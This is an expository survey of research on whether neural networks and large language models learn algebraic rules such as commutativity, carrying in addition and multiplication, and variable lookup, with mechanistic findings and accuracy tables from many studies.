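A single attention head in the last layer does most of the copying, from both exact and mirrored facts. To measure its effect, the researchers took the head's output from a sequence where the answer could be copied and inserted it into one where copying was impossible. The average effect on the answer's probability was 0.91 for exact facts and 0.48 for mirrored ones.

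They then checked which letter the head's output favoured most. In cyclic groups, this was the correct answer in over 99% of cases when the sequence contained the exact fact and in 97% when it contained only the mirrored one. In dihedral groups, the head still did well with exact facts, but with mirrored facts it favoured the correct answer only 32.5% of the time. It was still copying, since in 97% of these cases it favoured the letter it attended to most, whether or not that letter was right.

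Copying the result whether or not a pair commutes would produce a figure of about this size, because among pairs of different elements, both orders give the same result for 40% of pairs in the triangle's symmetry group, 57% in the square's and 33% in the pentagon's. The head shows no sign of distinguishing pairs that commute from those that don't.

The attention head also does not filter out false versions of exact facts. When Todd and colleagues inserted a duplicate of the relevant fact with a false answer, the head attended to both copies and raised the scores of both answers.

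### Identity and elimination

For questions that involve the identity, such as dm in the table, one head raises the scores of both letters in the question. The copying head also attends to earlier facts that reveal the identity, such as bd=b, and lowers the score of d, leaving m as the answer.

Interventions support this account. The researchers found a direction in the activity of the last attention layer that separates questions with the identity from the rest. When they pushed the activity along this direction in 5,000 questions without the identity, the model answered with one of the question's own letters 99.2% of the time. The push alone raised the scores of both letters about equally. When the researchers also inserted a false fact that made the left-hand letter look like the identity, the model gave the right-hand letter in 96.1% of cases. It gave the left-hand letter in 79.6% of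 cases when the false fact made the right-hand letter look like the identity.

The networks that Kvinge and colleagues trained on one fixed table showed no sign of learning the identity rule, perhaps because it covers only 2% of a table with 100 elements. It covers 23% of a table with eight elements, and a network could use it to answer nearly 30% of the held-out questions in Todd and colleagues' task.

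Several heads contribute to elimination. One places 74% of its attention on the answers of facts that share the question's left-hand letter, another places 57% on the answers of facts that share the right-hand letter, and both lower the scores of those answers. The researchers also found a small part of the last attention layer's activity that represents which letters belong to the group. When they transferred it from one sequence to another, the model gave the answer the hypothesis predicted in 99.8% of cases. A similar test for the eliminated letters gave nearly perfect results once they excluded questions involving the identity.

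### Knowledge of commutativity or a useful habit

The copying head uses the symmetry by finding the answer to kp and copying it as the answer to pk. Angle-adding networks instead calculate the sum separately for each order. The head is closer to the program that sorts its inputs and looks up the result.

But the head copies mirrored facts even where order matters, which a model that had learned commutativity as a property of some operations would not do. The copying is better described as a heuristic that usually helps. The mirrored answer is always right in a cyclic group, and in a dihedral group it is still more likely to be right than a random letter. BERT similarly reversed facts about relations that were not symmetric.

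The model can still be right when this head is wrong. According to Todd and colleagues, the identity and cancellation mechanisms "refine the prediction". Suppose the question is pk, the sequence contains kp=b, and p and k do not commute. The table then contains two other products equal to b, one with p on the left and a letter other than k on the right, and one with k on the right and a letter other than p on the left. If either is in the sequence, cancellation rules out b as the answer. If p and k do commute, neither product exists, so correct cancellation never rules out a correctly copied answer.

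This explains how the model could correct the habit. But the high accuracy on held-out dihedral questions is not evidence that it does, because those sequences contain no mirrored fact to copy. A direct test would be to give the model a misleading mirrored fact, switch off the two eliminating heads, and check whether it then gives the copied answer.

The order of learning also suggests that the habit comes first and the correction later. The same stages recurred across training runs:

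1. The model learns where "=" and the commas go.
2. It learns which letters belong to the same group. At about the same time, it begins to favour the letters in the question, which is enough for about 50% accuracy on identity questions.
3. It learns to copy exact facts, and then mirrored ones.
4. It learns to recognise the identity and to eliminate answers, improving at both together.
5. It begins to solve some questions that require associativity.

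### What makes a network learn such rules

A network may complete new sequences accurately without having learned a rule about roles, relying instead on habits about particular symbols. Li and Webb (2026), in *What drives the emergence of symbolic mechanisms in large language models?*, trained transformers on the ABA and ABB patterns that Marcus used with infants. Each sequence gave one complete example in arbitrary symbols, followed by two new symbols for the model to complete in the same way. To test whether the model represented the rule, the researchers changed the internal activity at the example's third symbol from "A" to "B", or the reverse, and counted how often the model switched to the other rule's answer.

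With 100 symbols and two rules, the models handled new sequences well, but the intervention switched only 5% of answers. It switched 95% with ten rules, and nearly all with two rules and at least 500 symbols. The models with few symbols had learned a shortcut based on simple statistics, though much longer training eventually replaced it. Todd and colleagues' task removes most such shortcuts from the start by reassigning the letters in every sequence.

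Li and Webb found the same signs of a rule in MLPs and concluded that varied data matter more than architecture. Their result does not contradict the theorem about unseen symbols, because they tested familiar symbols in new roles.

One network can also use different methods for symbols with fixed meanings and symbols whose meanings change. Russin, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Geometric and algebraic inference in humans and neural networks*, tested this with orderings, where A > B and B > C imply A > C. If a model has learned the items' ranks in training, items far apart in the order should be easier to compare because their ranks differ more. They should be harder to compare if the model has to chain together facts given in the sequence, because that takes more steps. Transformers trained from scratch showed both effects, as did people and 15 of 18 large language models. The researchers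 had trained their own transformers to reason step by step, so the language models are better evidence that chaining can arise without such training.

### Looking up a variable before adding

Exoo and colleagues designed a task in which each sequence assigns numbers to some of 12 variables and then gives a sum to compute modulo 59. For example, after b=17, the answer to 14+b is 31. Some sums contain two variables, and others contain only numbers.

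The researchers kept certain variables out of one position in the sum throughout training, so the network might see 14+b but never b+14. It answered such reversed sums correctly 99.6% of the time. They also removed about 30% of the 3,481 ordered pairs of numbers from training, whether written directly or through variables, and the network got 99.4% of those right. If they removed the pairs at random, about 70% of the missing pairs still appeared in training in reverse order, so a network that could only swap the two numbers would have scored about 70%.

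The two-layer transformer answers in three steps:

1. In the first layer, each assigned number picks up the name of the variable before it, so 17 carries the label "b". The "=" sign picks up the names of the symbols in the sum.
2. In the second layer, the "=" sign attends to the numbers whose labels match those names, and so retrieves 17 for b.
3. The final layer of neurons adds the two numbers, using the same kind of waves as networks with fixed symbols.

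The third step is the same whether the sum contains variables or numbers. The network therefore carries over its ability to look up b from 14+b to b+14, rather than reusing the answer 31. Once it has retrieved b's value, 17, it still has to compute 17+14, which it may have seen in training as a sum of plain numbers.

The design resembles Perin and Deny's experiment with rotated digits, since most variables appeared in both places and a few in only one. Their networks did not extend the pattern to the incomplete digit, but this network extended it to the incomplete variables. A likely reason is that a transformer uses the same embedding for b in both places.

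The network learned to add plain numbers in the first 5,000 steps and to look up most variables soon afterwards. But until about step 14,500 it failed when b was in its unfamiliar place, because attention from the "=" sign to b was too weak. This error disappeared over the next 1,500 steps. No training example had b in that place, so the improvement must have come from training on other sequences. In a second run, the same late correction happened with a different variable.

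After 30,000 training steps, the network could add unseen pairs of plain numbers only if training had included at least about a quarter of all pairs. It could handle every sum of two variables only if training had included roughly one such sum for every five sums of plain numbers. Exoo and colleagues also proved, for a simplified model, that a single step of gradient descent on sums with one variable can create the matching in step 2. The proof assumes that the first layer and the addition mechanism already work.

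All 12 variables appeared in training, so these results do not show that the network could look up a new one. Unlike Todd and colleagues' model, the network never had to learn when order matters, because the only operation was addition.

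## The same rule at every digit: addition of longer numbers

Addition modulo 59 has a finite table, so no test can contain a number larger than those in the table. Ordinary addition has no largest number. People manage it by writing numbers as digits and applying one rule to every column. Let aᵢ and bᵢ be the digits in column i, counting from the right, and let cᵢ be the carry into that column, with no carry into the first. The answer's digit sᵢ and the next carry are

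sᵢ = (aᵢ + bᵢ + cᵢ) mod 10,

cᵢ₊₁ = 1 if aᵢ + bᵢ + cᵢ ≥ 10, and 0 otherwise.

The global property is that this rule is the same for every i. The rule has only 10 × 10 × 2 = 200 cases, so a learner that knows them and applies them in every column can add numbers of any length. Length generalisation means success on inputs longer than any seen in training.

The sum 4,738 + 5,262 needs a carry in every column:

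| | Ones | Tens | Hundreds | Thousands |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits | 8, 2 | 3, 6 | 7, 2 | 4, 5 |
| Carry in | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Total | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Digit written | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Carry out | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The sum 5,262 + 4,738 is 10,000. If the last digit of 5,262 were 1, no carry would start and the answer would be 9,999, so changing the last digit of one number can change every digit of the answer. Such sums are rare. A column passes on a carry that it would not have produced itself only when its two digits add up to 9, which 10 of the 100 possible pairs do. In a random sum, the chance that a carry travels through k further columns is therefore 10^(−k), or 2^(−k) in binary.

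### The Neural GPU

In 2015, Kaiser and Sutskever introduced the Neural GPU, a network that applies the same small filters at every position and repeats this as many times as the input has symbols. The architecture therefore treats all columns alike even before training. In *Extensions and Limitations of the Neural GPU* (2016), Price, Zaremba and Sutskever trained such networks on numbers of up to 20 digits. The networks got every digit right in more than 99% of random sums of 100-digit numbers.

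The networks failed much more often when a carry had to pass through many digits. Price and colleagues trained a decimal adder from 1,121 random starts and found the carry length at which each network began to get most answers wrong. For 94% of the networks, this was between seven and nine digits. Another 5.5% lasted to at least 33 digits, and the best reached 112.

A network that fails nearly every time a carry is long could still answer thousands of random sums perfectly, because random sums almost never contain such a carry. A column starts a carry with probability 0.45, and that carry passes through seven more columns with probability 10^(−7), so fewer than one random 100-digit sum in 200,000 contains a carry that long.

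Including long carries in the training data helped only with carries no longer than the training numbers. Networks usually handled carries across 20 digits but not across 30.

Multiplication had a similar weakness. Leading zeros never change a product, but networks that had error rates under 1% on random 100-digit numbers often failed to multiply single digits with many zeros in front. One network multiplied 2 × 2 correctly but got it wrong when 99 zeros preceded each 2.

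Masked diffusion models, a more recent kind of model, have the same trouble with carries. They can fill in the digits of an answer in any order, and usually start with the ones they predict most confidently. *The Confidence Shortcut* (2026) reports that they can be reliable on ordinary sums and still fail on long carries, even when the numbers are no longer than usual. Making one model write the lowest digit first restored its accuracy, which suggests that it had learned to add the columns but wrote the digits in the wrong order. Another model still made many errors when it wrote the lowest digit first.

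### Why short sums do not determine the rule

Suppose that no training number has more than three digits. "Add the numbers" fits the data, but so does "add the last three digits and ignore the rest". Chen, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Low-Dimension-to-High-Dimension Generalization And Its Implications for Length Generalization*, proved that no learner can extend every function correctly from short inputs to long ones. They treat each column as a dimension, so longer numbers have more dimensions. Let c₁ and c₂ be any two functions that agree on all the short inputs. Then

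Σ E[ℓ(c₁(x), f(x))] = Σ E[ℓ(c₂(x), f(x))],

where both sums run over every function f that agrees with c₁ and c₂ on the short inputs, x is a random input from the larger space, and ℓ is 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one. If every continuation of the short data is equally likely to be the true one, then c₁ and c₂ do equally well on average. A learner can do better only if it starts with some assumption, such as that all columns follow one rule. Chen and colleagues state the theorem for any measure of error, but it can fail for measures such as squared error, where a guess near the middle of the range is closer on average.

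A few longer training examples can help a lot, because they rule out functions that ignore the extra digits. Chen and colleagues use this to explain an earlier finding that including a tiny fraction of long sequences in training greatly improves length generalisation. Henry and colleagues likewise found, in their bounds for transformers, that using longer training examples can be exponentially more efficient than adding more of them.

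Training may also have to include every kind of column. *NCPU* (2026) trained networks made of identical cells on a grid to add binary numbers. Networks trained on two-bit numbers became less accurate as the test numbers grew longer, while length made little difference to those trained on three or more bits. The paper suggests, without having tested it, that this is because two-bit sums have no middle column, so training on them never includes a column that both receives a carry and passes one on.

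### What a transformer finds easy

A transformer has a fixed number of layers, so it cannot repeat a step once per digit as the Neural GPU does. But it can write its answer one symbol at a time and read what it has already written. In RASP-L, the programming language Zhou and colleagues use in their account of the 20-bit AND task, a program can change the symbol at each position or, for each position, combine the contents of earlier positions that meet some condition. It can also check which of two positions comes first and move from one position to the next. It cannot contain loops or do arithmetic on positions, such as finding the middle of the input.

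Their conjecture is that a transformer will probably generalise to longer inputs under three conditions:

- A single transformer can perform the task at every length.
- The task has a short program in RASP-L.
- The training data are varied enough that no shorter program fits them but fails on longer inputs.

Copying illustrates the conjecture. If all the symbols are different, a transformer can find the symbol it has just written in the original and write the one that follows. Transformers trained on strings of up to 40 symbols copied strings of 50 perfectly. If symbols repeat, this method is ambiguous and the network has to keep track of exact positions. Transformers failed on longer inputs when symbols repeated.

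Ordinary addition poses two problems. The network writes the highest digit first, although that digit can depend on a carry from the lowest. It also has to find the two digits that belong to the same column, which requires arithmetic on positions. Zhou and colleagues' transformers did no better than chance on sums five or more symbols longer than those in training.

Changing the format solved both problems. The researchers put a letter before each digit to mark its column and reversed the answer, so that 54 + 37 = 91 became "a5b4+a3b7>b1a9". The transformer can then find matching digits by looking for matching letters. Reversing the answer also makes the carry easy to work out, because a column has produced a carry exactly when the digit written there is smaller than the sum of the column's two digits. In 4,738 + 5,262, for example, the digits in the tens column are 3 and 6, which add up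 to 9, but the answer has a 0 there, so the column must have produced a carry.

Zhou and colleagues tested 50-digit sums with the longest possible carries, like longer versions of 381 + 619. With letters and reversed answers, most of the 20 runs were perfect once the training numbers had more than 40 digits. With letters but the usual answer order, transformers generalised to longer random sums but failed on the long carries. They solved those too after the researchers made carries of every length equally common in the training data, which ruled out the shortcut of looking only a few columns back.

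So these transformers learned to carry, and could do so over more columns than in any training example. But the increase from a little over 40 digits to 50 is modest, and the letters marked which digits to combine. The researchers also shifted the training examples to random positions in the transformer's input window. Otherwise, the vectors for later positions would have been untrained, much like the embeddings of unseen symbols.

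### A theorem about longer inputs

The conjecture relies on someone finding a short program, and failing to find one does not prove that none exists. *A Formal Framework for Understanding Length Generalization in Transformers* (Huang, Yang and colleagues, 2024) made the conjecture precise enough to prove results in both directions.

Their theorem concerns an idealised learner. For each length n, the learner chooses a transformer that is right on every input of up to n/2 symbols and is about as simple as possible. Complexity here covers the number of layers and attention heads, the precision of the numbers, the size of the weights and the strength of attention that depends on position alone. The learner generalises if, beyond some length N₀, every transformer it chooses is right on all inputs of up to n symbols and has complexity below a fixed limit. By the theorem, this happens if and only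 if one idealised transformer can compute the function at all lengths while using position in just two ways. Its attention can depend on the distance between positions only within a fixed window, and its position vectors must repeat with a fixed period.

The proof works by elimination. Only finitely many algorithms are possible when complexity and the use of position are limited. Each incorrect algorithm gives a wrong answer at some input length, and the learner rejects it once the training inputs are that long, so eventually only correct algorithms remain.

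Addition of n-digit numbers falls outside the guarantee. Huang and colleagues proved that their idealised transformer needs only about log N bits of information from the first half of a 2N-symbol input to process the second half. Addition needs far more, since even adding zero to a number means copying all its digits, and each digit contains more than three bits.

Their results also show why carries are difficult even when the digits are already in matching pairs. Each column, read from the lowest, can be labelled b if its digits add up to 10 or more, a if they add up to 8 or less, and e if they add up to exactly 9. The carry out of the last column is 1 exactly when the last letter other than e is b. Huang and colleagues studied this pattern as an abstract language, proved that no program in their formal version of RASP-L can recognise it, and found that trained transformers failed on longer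 examples of it. If the transformer has access to the answer digits it has already written, it can work out the carry from the previous column alone, which fits Zhou and colleagues' success with reversed answers.

The researchers trained transformers on inputs of up to 50 symbols and tested them on inputs of 101 to 150. The transformers succeeded on the 13 formal languages for which the researchers had found a program, and failed on the four for which the researchers had proved that none exists.

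The theorem assumes that the learner is given the right answer to every short input and always finds a solution close to the simplest, whereas real training uses a sample and gradient descent. It also assumes a fixed set of symbols, so it does not cover column letters if every extra digit needs a new one. It gives no estimate of N₀. For functions outside the guarantee, such as addition, the theorem shows that the transformers' complexity would have to keep growing with n, not that generalisation from n/2 to n is impossible.

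### Recurrent networks and other ways to carry

A recurrent network can keep the carry in its internal state as it moves from column to column. Dawes, Segert and colleagues (2025) used such networks in *A Group Theoretic Analysis of the Symmetries Underlying Base Addition* to test which kinds of carrying a network learns best.

Addition can carry values other than 1. In base 3 one can carry a 2 instead, and counting then runs 00, 02, 01, 20, 22, 21, 10, 12, 11, which is ordinary counting with the digits 1 and 2 exchanged. Other systems carry different values for different pairs of digits. Base 4 has 16 carry functions that work for two-digit numbers, but some of them fail on longer ones. In one such system, (001 + 002) + 003 is 322 but 001 + (002 + 003) is 022, so addition is no longer associative.

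Dawes and colleagues trained recurrent networks with one layer and three to five hidden units, one for each digit of the base. The networks trained on all sums of three-digit numbers, receiving the digits in pairs, lowest first. With the usual carry function, and with others that always carry the same value, they were nearly perfect on six-digit numbers and still did well on ten-digit ones. They did worse on most carry functions with several values, especially those that often violated associativity. The researchers attribute this to the more complex structure of those functions. Carry functions with several values also require the network to remember more than two possible carries, which may be hard with so few units.

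Accuracy on longer numbers was higher in base 5 than in base 3. Dawes and colleagues suggest that this is because base 5 had more training sums, 5^6 = 15,625 instead of 3^6 = 729. Carries may also matter, because random tests in base 5 contain fewer long carries. With the usual carry, a random column passes on an incoming carry a third of the time in base 3 and a fifth of the time in base 5.

The researchers acknowledge that their format had already matched the digits and put them in the right order, and that their architecture applied the same weights at every column. The network still had to learn how to add two digits, when to carry, and how to remember the carry until the next column.

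*Rational Transductors* (2026) reports generalisation to much longer numbers. A network designed to learn finite-state automata (machines that move between a fixed number of states as they read) was trained on numbers of 10 to 40 digits and added 1,000-digit numbers without error. A standard transformer scored 0% at 100 digits. The comparison may exaggerate the transformer's difficulty with carrying, because the transformer used a learned vector for each position, and the vectors for later positions get no training unless the examples are shifted into those positions.

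### Learning from the working

Networks have generalised to the longest numbers when trained on the steps of the calculation as well as the answer. In *Exact Learning of Arithmetic with Differentiable Agents*, Papazov, D'Angelo and Flammarion (2025) trained networks to imitate a program that adds numbers on a grid. At each step the program reads a symbol, writes one and moves by at most one square. The training data included these steps but not the program's internal state. The networks learned binary addition from 20 examples and decimal addition from 225, with numbers of at most three digits. The researchers found no errors in their best networks up to 3,850 binary or 2,450 decimal digits, at which point the tests ran out of memory.

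At each length, they tested ten random sums and every pair of numbers that each repeat a single digit, which they had found to be the hardest cases. Neither kind of test is likely to include a carry that passes through many columns. In 111…1 + 111…1 every column starts its own carry, and in 111…1 + 000…0 there are no carries. Adding 1 to 111…1 would have been a more direct check for the Neural GPU's weakness.

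A follow-up, *Differentiable Exact Learning* (2026), reached 5,000 digits for addition and 1,000 for multiplication in several runs, though success depended on the training schedule. The researchers also built faulty programs that reproduce the steps in the training examples, so showing a network every step of short sums does not guarantee that it learns the right rule.

Wei (2026), in *On the Spatiotemporal Dynamics of Generalization in Neural Networks*, tested the longest carries. A network with 99 adjustable numbers, trained on 16-bit sums, added million-bit numbers without error, including 111…1 + 1. It updates every column from its neighbours and repeats this until nothing changes, which took 22 steps for a random million-bit sum and 1,000,001 for the longest carry. After each step it rounds its internal values to whole symbols so that small errors can't build up. But Wei trained the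 network on the correct next step from randomly chosen states, so it had to fit a small table that Wei already knew. The result shows that a learned local rule can run for a million steps without error, but not that a network can discover the rule from sums and their answers.

### Multiplication

Long multiplication also repeats one rule, but each digit of the answer combines many pairs of digits. If position 0 is the ones column, the running total at position k is

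ĉₖ = (sum of all aᵢbⱼ with i + j = k) + rₖ₋₁,

where rₖ₋₁ is the carry from the previous position. The answer's digit is ĉₖ mod 10, and the next carry is ĉₖ divided by 10, rounded down. For 12 × 34, the totals are 2 × 4 = 8, then 1 × 4 + 2 × 3 = 10, then 1 × 3 + 1 = 4, which gives 408.

Bai, Pres and colleagues (2025), in *Why Can't Transformers Learn Multiplication?*, trained small transformers to multiply two four-digit numbers, with all digits in reverse order. After ordinary training on 80,800 examples, the network got the whole product right less than 1% of the time. It learned the product's three lowest digits and its highest, but never the four in the middle, and a transformer with six times as many layers did no better. Changing one input digit at a time showed that the network's middle output digits did not depend on all the input digits they should.

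Either of two changes to training solved the problem. In one, the examples at first included the written working, and the researchers removed a little more of it after each pass through the data until only the question and answer remained. Accuracy reached 100%. In the other, the examples never included the working, but the network was also trained to predict the running total ĉₖ at each position. Accuracy reached 99%. So the architecture could represent the calculation, but ordinary training had not taught the network to do it.

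In the network trained with disappearing steps, first-layer heads each attended to a pair of digits and stored information about their product. Second-layer heads then collected the products needed for the next digit of the answer. A probe recovered the running total much more accurately from this network than from the one that failed. The evidence for this mechanism comes mainly from attention patterns and probes, not from experiments that changed the stored products.

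All the numbers had four digits, so the experiment did not test length generalisation. The successful network also used a different pattern of attention for each digit of the answer. A network can therefore get every digit right without having a single rule that would also work for a fifth digit.

Bai and colleagues blame the failure on the difficulty of learning connections between distant digits. Wei (2026), in *On the Mirage of Long-Range Dependency, with an Application to Integer Multiplication*, replies that the distance comes from writing the numbers in a line. Wei instead placed every product aᵢbⱼ on a two-dimensional grid, where each step of the calculation involves only neighbouring cells. A network with 321 parameters learned these steps from numbers of two to six bits and then made no errors in tests on numbers of up to 4,096 bits.

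Wei trained transformers, an MLP and Mamba, another network for sequences, on the same grid in the same way. All learned to predict a single step perfectly but failed when they had to repeat it on larger grids. Because the data and encoding were the same, this comparison is good evidence that a local rule with shared weights helps with longer numbers. However, as in the addition experiment, Wei supplied the correct steps, and the grid already contained all the products of individual digits. At the larger sizes Wei tested 50 random pairs, and 50 correct answers are compatible with an error rate of up to about 6%.

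### The longest extensions so far

The results for addition differ in what the training showed as much as in how far the networks went:

| Study | What training showed | Longest training numbers | Result on longer numbers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Price and colleagues | answers | 20 digits | over 99% of random 100-digit sums, but failures on long carries |
| Zhou and colleagues | reversed answers, with column letters | just over 40 digits | most runs perfect at 50 digits, even with the longest carries |
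| Dawes and colleagues | answers, with digits in matching pairs | 3 digits | nearly perfect at 6 digits, good at 10 |
| *Rational Transductors* | answers, digit by digit | 40 digits | perfect at 1,000 digits |
| Papazov and colleagues | every visible step | 3 digits | no errors found up to 3,850 binary digits |
| Wei | the correct next step from random states | 16 bits | no errors at a million bits, even with the longest carry |

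Ordinary transformers have fallen far short of the largest of these extensions. According to Papazov and colleagues, reversed digits, column markers and similar aids usually extend addition to two to three times the training length, with high but imperfect accuracy. Training a transformer on its own answers to longer problems can take it further. *Self-Improving Transformers Overcome Easy-to-Hard and Length Generalization Challenges* (2025) cites earlier work that went from 6 digits to 24 this way. *The Expressive Power of Low Precision Softmax Transformers with (Summarized) Chain-of-Thought* (2026) still describes large extensions as difficult to achieve reliably with transformers, even with carefully tuned position vectors and training, though apparently possible in some cases with recurrent networks.

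## Large language models: changed order, changed symbols and irrelevant sentences

Researchers who train a small network on addition know which sums they left out, but nobody knows which sums are missing when a large language model is trained on much of the internet. Researchers therefore usually test large language models by changing a question in a way that should make no difference, such as swapping the order of two numbers, replacing the digits with other symbols, or adding an irrelevant sentence. Most published results are for models from 2023 to early 2025, which newer models have surpassed.

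### Sums in both orders

*Do Large Language Models Truly Grasp Addition?* (Yan, Lu and colleagues, 2025) tested models on 100,000 sums of two whole numbers with up to 20 digits. The sums formed 50,000 pairs, each with the same two numbers in both orders. The models, all now superseded, ranged from Llama 2 to an experimental version of Gemini 2.5 Pro. Claude 3.5 Sonnet got 99.8% of the sums right, and Llama 3.1 8B got 43%.

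Krubiński, in *Basic Arithmetic Properties in the Space of Language Model Prompts*, had already examined whether models give the same result for 13+37 and 37+13, and how large their errors were. Yan and colleagues looked only at whether each answer was right, and counted a violation of commutativity when a model got A+B right but B+A wrong. They therefore did not count pairs of different wrong answers, which also violate commutativity.

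The researchers ran most sums ten times and required the same outcome in at least five runs, or in all ten. They also varied the temperature, which controls how randomly a model picks its next symbol. The highest number of violations was 13,324 of the 50,000 pairs, or 27%, for Llama 3.1 8B at temperature 0. The abstract gives the maximum as 20%, which may be an average, since the three small models tested at temperature 0 had 11,918, 13,324 and 7,442 violations, a mean of 21.8%.

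Yan and colleagues conclude that the models match patterns and have not learned the rule of addition. But a model that follows the rule and sometimes slips will also violate commutativity. Suppose it gets each sum right with probability p, and its errors in the two orders are independent. Exactly one order is then right in a fraction

2p(1 − p)

of pairs. At 90% accuracy this is 18%. It is half that if only one direction counts, meaning that A+B is right and B+A is wrong but not the reverse. The caption of the paper's table describes a count in one direction, while the text describes a count in both, so the comparison needs both baselines.

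| Model | Accuracy | Violations counted | Expected from independent errors, one direction | Expected, both directions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 33% | 11,918 | 11,000 | 22,100 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 43% | 13,324 | 12,300 | 24,600 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 83% | 7,442 | 7,100 | 14,100 |

The counts are 5% to 9% above what independent errors would produce if the caption is right, and a little over half that number if the text is right. The comparison is approximate because the accuracy figures appear to come from runs at temperature 0.7. On either reading, though, there are not many more violations than we would expect from the models' error rates.

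A count well above the baseline would be more revealing. A model that succeeded only when the larger number came first would have an accuracy of about 50% and violate commutativity in nearly every pair, whereas independent errors at that accuracy would do so in 50%. A count well below the baseline would mean that the two orders tend to fail together. Length alone would explain some of this, because Qwen2.5 7B got 99% of three-digit sums right but only 58% of 20-digit ones, so long sums will often fail in both orders. It would be better to calculate a baseline for each length.

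At temperature 0, a model always picks the most probable symbol, so ten runs of one sum should agree. Yet requiring all ten runs instead of five reduced Llama 3.1 8B's count from 13,324 to 4,546. Something other than the order of the numbers seems to have been changing its answers.

The strictest count at temperature 0.7 is better evidence that order matters. Llama 3.3 70B had 1,771 pairs that met the ten-run requirement. If this means ten right answers in one order and ten wrong answers in the other, and both orders had the same chance of success, the probability of such a split would be at most 2 × (1/4)^10, or about two in a million. Chance would then produce at most about 0.1 such pairs among 50,000. So this model was not commutative on about 3.5% of pairs. That still doesn't show that it lacked a rule for addition, because a flawed procedure can produce the same error every time it is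 given the same input.

Accuracy also did not fall steadily as numbers got longer. Many models did worse on numbers of four to six digits than on shorter ones, then improved at eight to ten. Yan and colleagues take this as a sign that the models use separate tricks for different lengths. The way a model splits numbers into symbols could also contribute. Llama 3, for instance, treats up to three digits as a single symbol, so an extra digit does not always add a symbol.

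### Digits replaced by letters

The rule of addition does not depend on what the digits look like. Yan and colleagues replaced the digits with letters. In one version, u, d, a and i stood for 0, 1, 2 and 3. The prompt included sums such as "a + d = i", an explanation of how to carry, and two worked examples, but not the key matching letters to digits.

| Model | Accuracy with digits | Accuracy with letters |
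|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 99.8% | 7.5% |
| GPT-4o | 93.4% | 9.6% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 98.9% | 16.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, experimental | 99.2% | 56.0% |

The best result came from a model that writes out its reasoning before answering. Training on either digits or letters did not carry over to the other. After extra training on digits, Qwen2.5 7B scored 97% on digits but 0% on letters. After training on letters, it scored 31% on letters and 0% on digits.

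The list of sums gave each pair in only one order. To find d + a, a model had to look up a + d, so the test for symbols also tested commutativity.

Long sums can also make a modest difficulty look like a total failure. If a model gets each column right with probability r, it gets all n columns right with probability r^n. In one follow-up with Qwen2.5 7B, a constant r of 74.5% fits the results remarkably well, taking the middle length of each band:

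| Digits | Observed accuracy with letters | Predicted by 0.745^n |
|---|---|---|
| 1–3 | 55.4% | 55.5% |
| 4–6 | 24.3% | 23.0% |
| 7–9 | 9.4% | 9.5% |
| 10–12 | 3.7% | 3.9% |
| 13–16 | 1.9% | 1.4% |
| 18–20 | 0.4% | 0.4% |

A model would perform this way if it applied the same unreliable procedure in every column. In another comparison, though, the same model's accuracy fell from 29% on the shortest sums to 0.07% on sums of four to six digits, much faster than it would with a constant error rate in each column.

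*Semantic Deception* (De Leeuw, Nahon and colleagues, 2025) tested GPT-4o, o1, DeepSeek-V3 and DeepSeek-R1 with an explicit key and much shorter sums, using numbers of three to five digits. Each model attempted five sums, ten times each. When meaningless strings of letters replaced the digits and the plus and equals signs, the models got between 94% and 100% right. GPT-4o scored 94% here and under 10% in the earlier test, so it did not fail there simply because it couldn't add in unfamiliar symbols.

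A model given a key to the new symbols can translate the sum into digits, add as usual and leave the answer in digits. The choice of symbols then doesn't affect the answer, but the model still does the addition with familiar symbols. Whether this counts as knowing the rule depends on whether the model must be able to apply the rule directly to new symbols.

De Leeuw and colleagues then chose symbols whose meanings could interfere with the task. In one case, 34825 + 6071 became "what is the capital of France , answer in one word". On questions of this kind, o1 still got 94% right and DeepSeek-V3 88%, but GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1 fell to 40%. GPT-4o always tried to do the sum, whereas DeepSeek-R1 sometimes answered the question instead. The key and the sums were as clear as before, so the words' irrelevant meaning had changed the answers. The test used only five sums, so the exact percentages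 may not apply to others.

### Facts learned in one direction

"A is B" implies "B is A" when "is" means identity. In *The Reversal Curse*, Berglund, Tong and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned GPT-3 and Llama models on invented facts of the form "[person] is the composer of [piece]". When asked who had composed the piece, the models were no more likely to give the right name than a random one. Training them on other facts stated in both orders did not help.

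The result was similar for real facts. GPT-4 could name a celebrity's parent 79% of the time, but could name the celebrity when given the parent only 33% of the time. The models could reverse a fact that appeared in the prompt, so the difficulty was in retrieving what they had learned in training, not in interpreting the word "is".

The training objective suggests why. A model that predicts the next word learns from "A is B" to give B a high probability after A. Probability theory links the two directions,

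P(A|B) = P(B|A) · P(A) / P(B),

but nothing forces a network to respect this equation. Zhu, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a Theoretical Understanding of the "Reversal Curse" via Training Dynamics*, proved for simplified models that strengthening the link from A to B need not strengthen the link from B to A. Golovneva, Allen-Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Reverse Training to Nurse the Reversal Curse*, reduced the problem by also training on text with the order reversed. In that case, the training data supply the missing direction.

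BERT, by contrast, did reverse held-out facts in Kassner and colleagues' experiment. Its training objective, filling in words anywhere in a sentence, may have helped, and so may the many examples of each symmetric relation. The two experiments differ in too many ways to separate these explanations.

### Irrelevant sentences

An irrelevant sentence in a word problem is an irrelevant input, though irrelevance is harder to define in language than for a function of bits. *GSM-Symbolic* (Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues, 2024) turned 100 questions from GSM8K, a set of primary-school maths problems, into templates and made 50 versions of each with new names and numbers. It also added a remark that should not affect the answer to the questions in a further set. In one question, a boy picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and twice Friday's number on Sunday, "but five of them were a bit smaller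 than average". The total is 190, but o1-mini and Llama 3 8B both subtracted the five small kiwis and answered 185.

| Model | New names and numbers | With an irrelevant remark |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 74.6% | 18.6% |
| GPT-4o | 94.9% | 63.1% |
| o1-mini | 94.5% | 66.0% |
| o1-preview | 92.7% | 77.4% |

Accuracy fell in all 25 models, and showing them eight solved versions of the same question without the remark made little difference for most. Mirzadeh and colleagues suggest that the models imitate solution steps from their training data, where nearly every number in a question matters.

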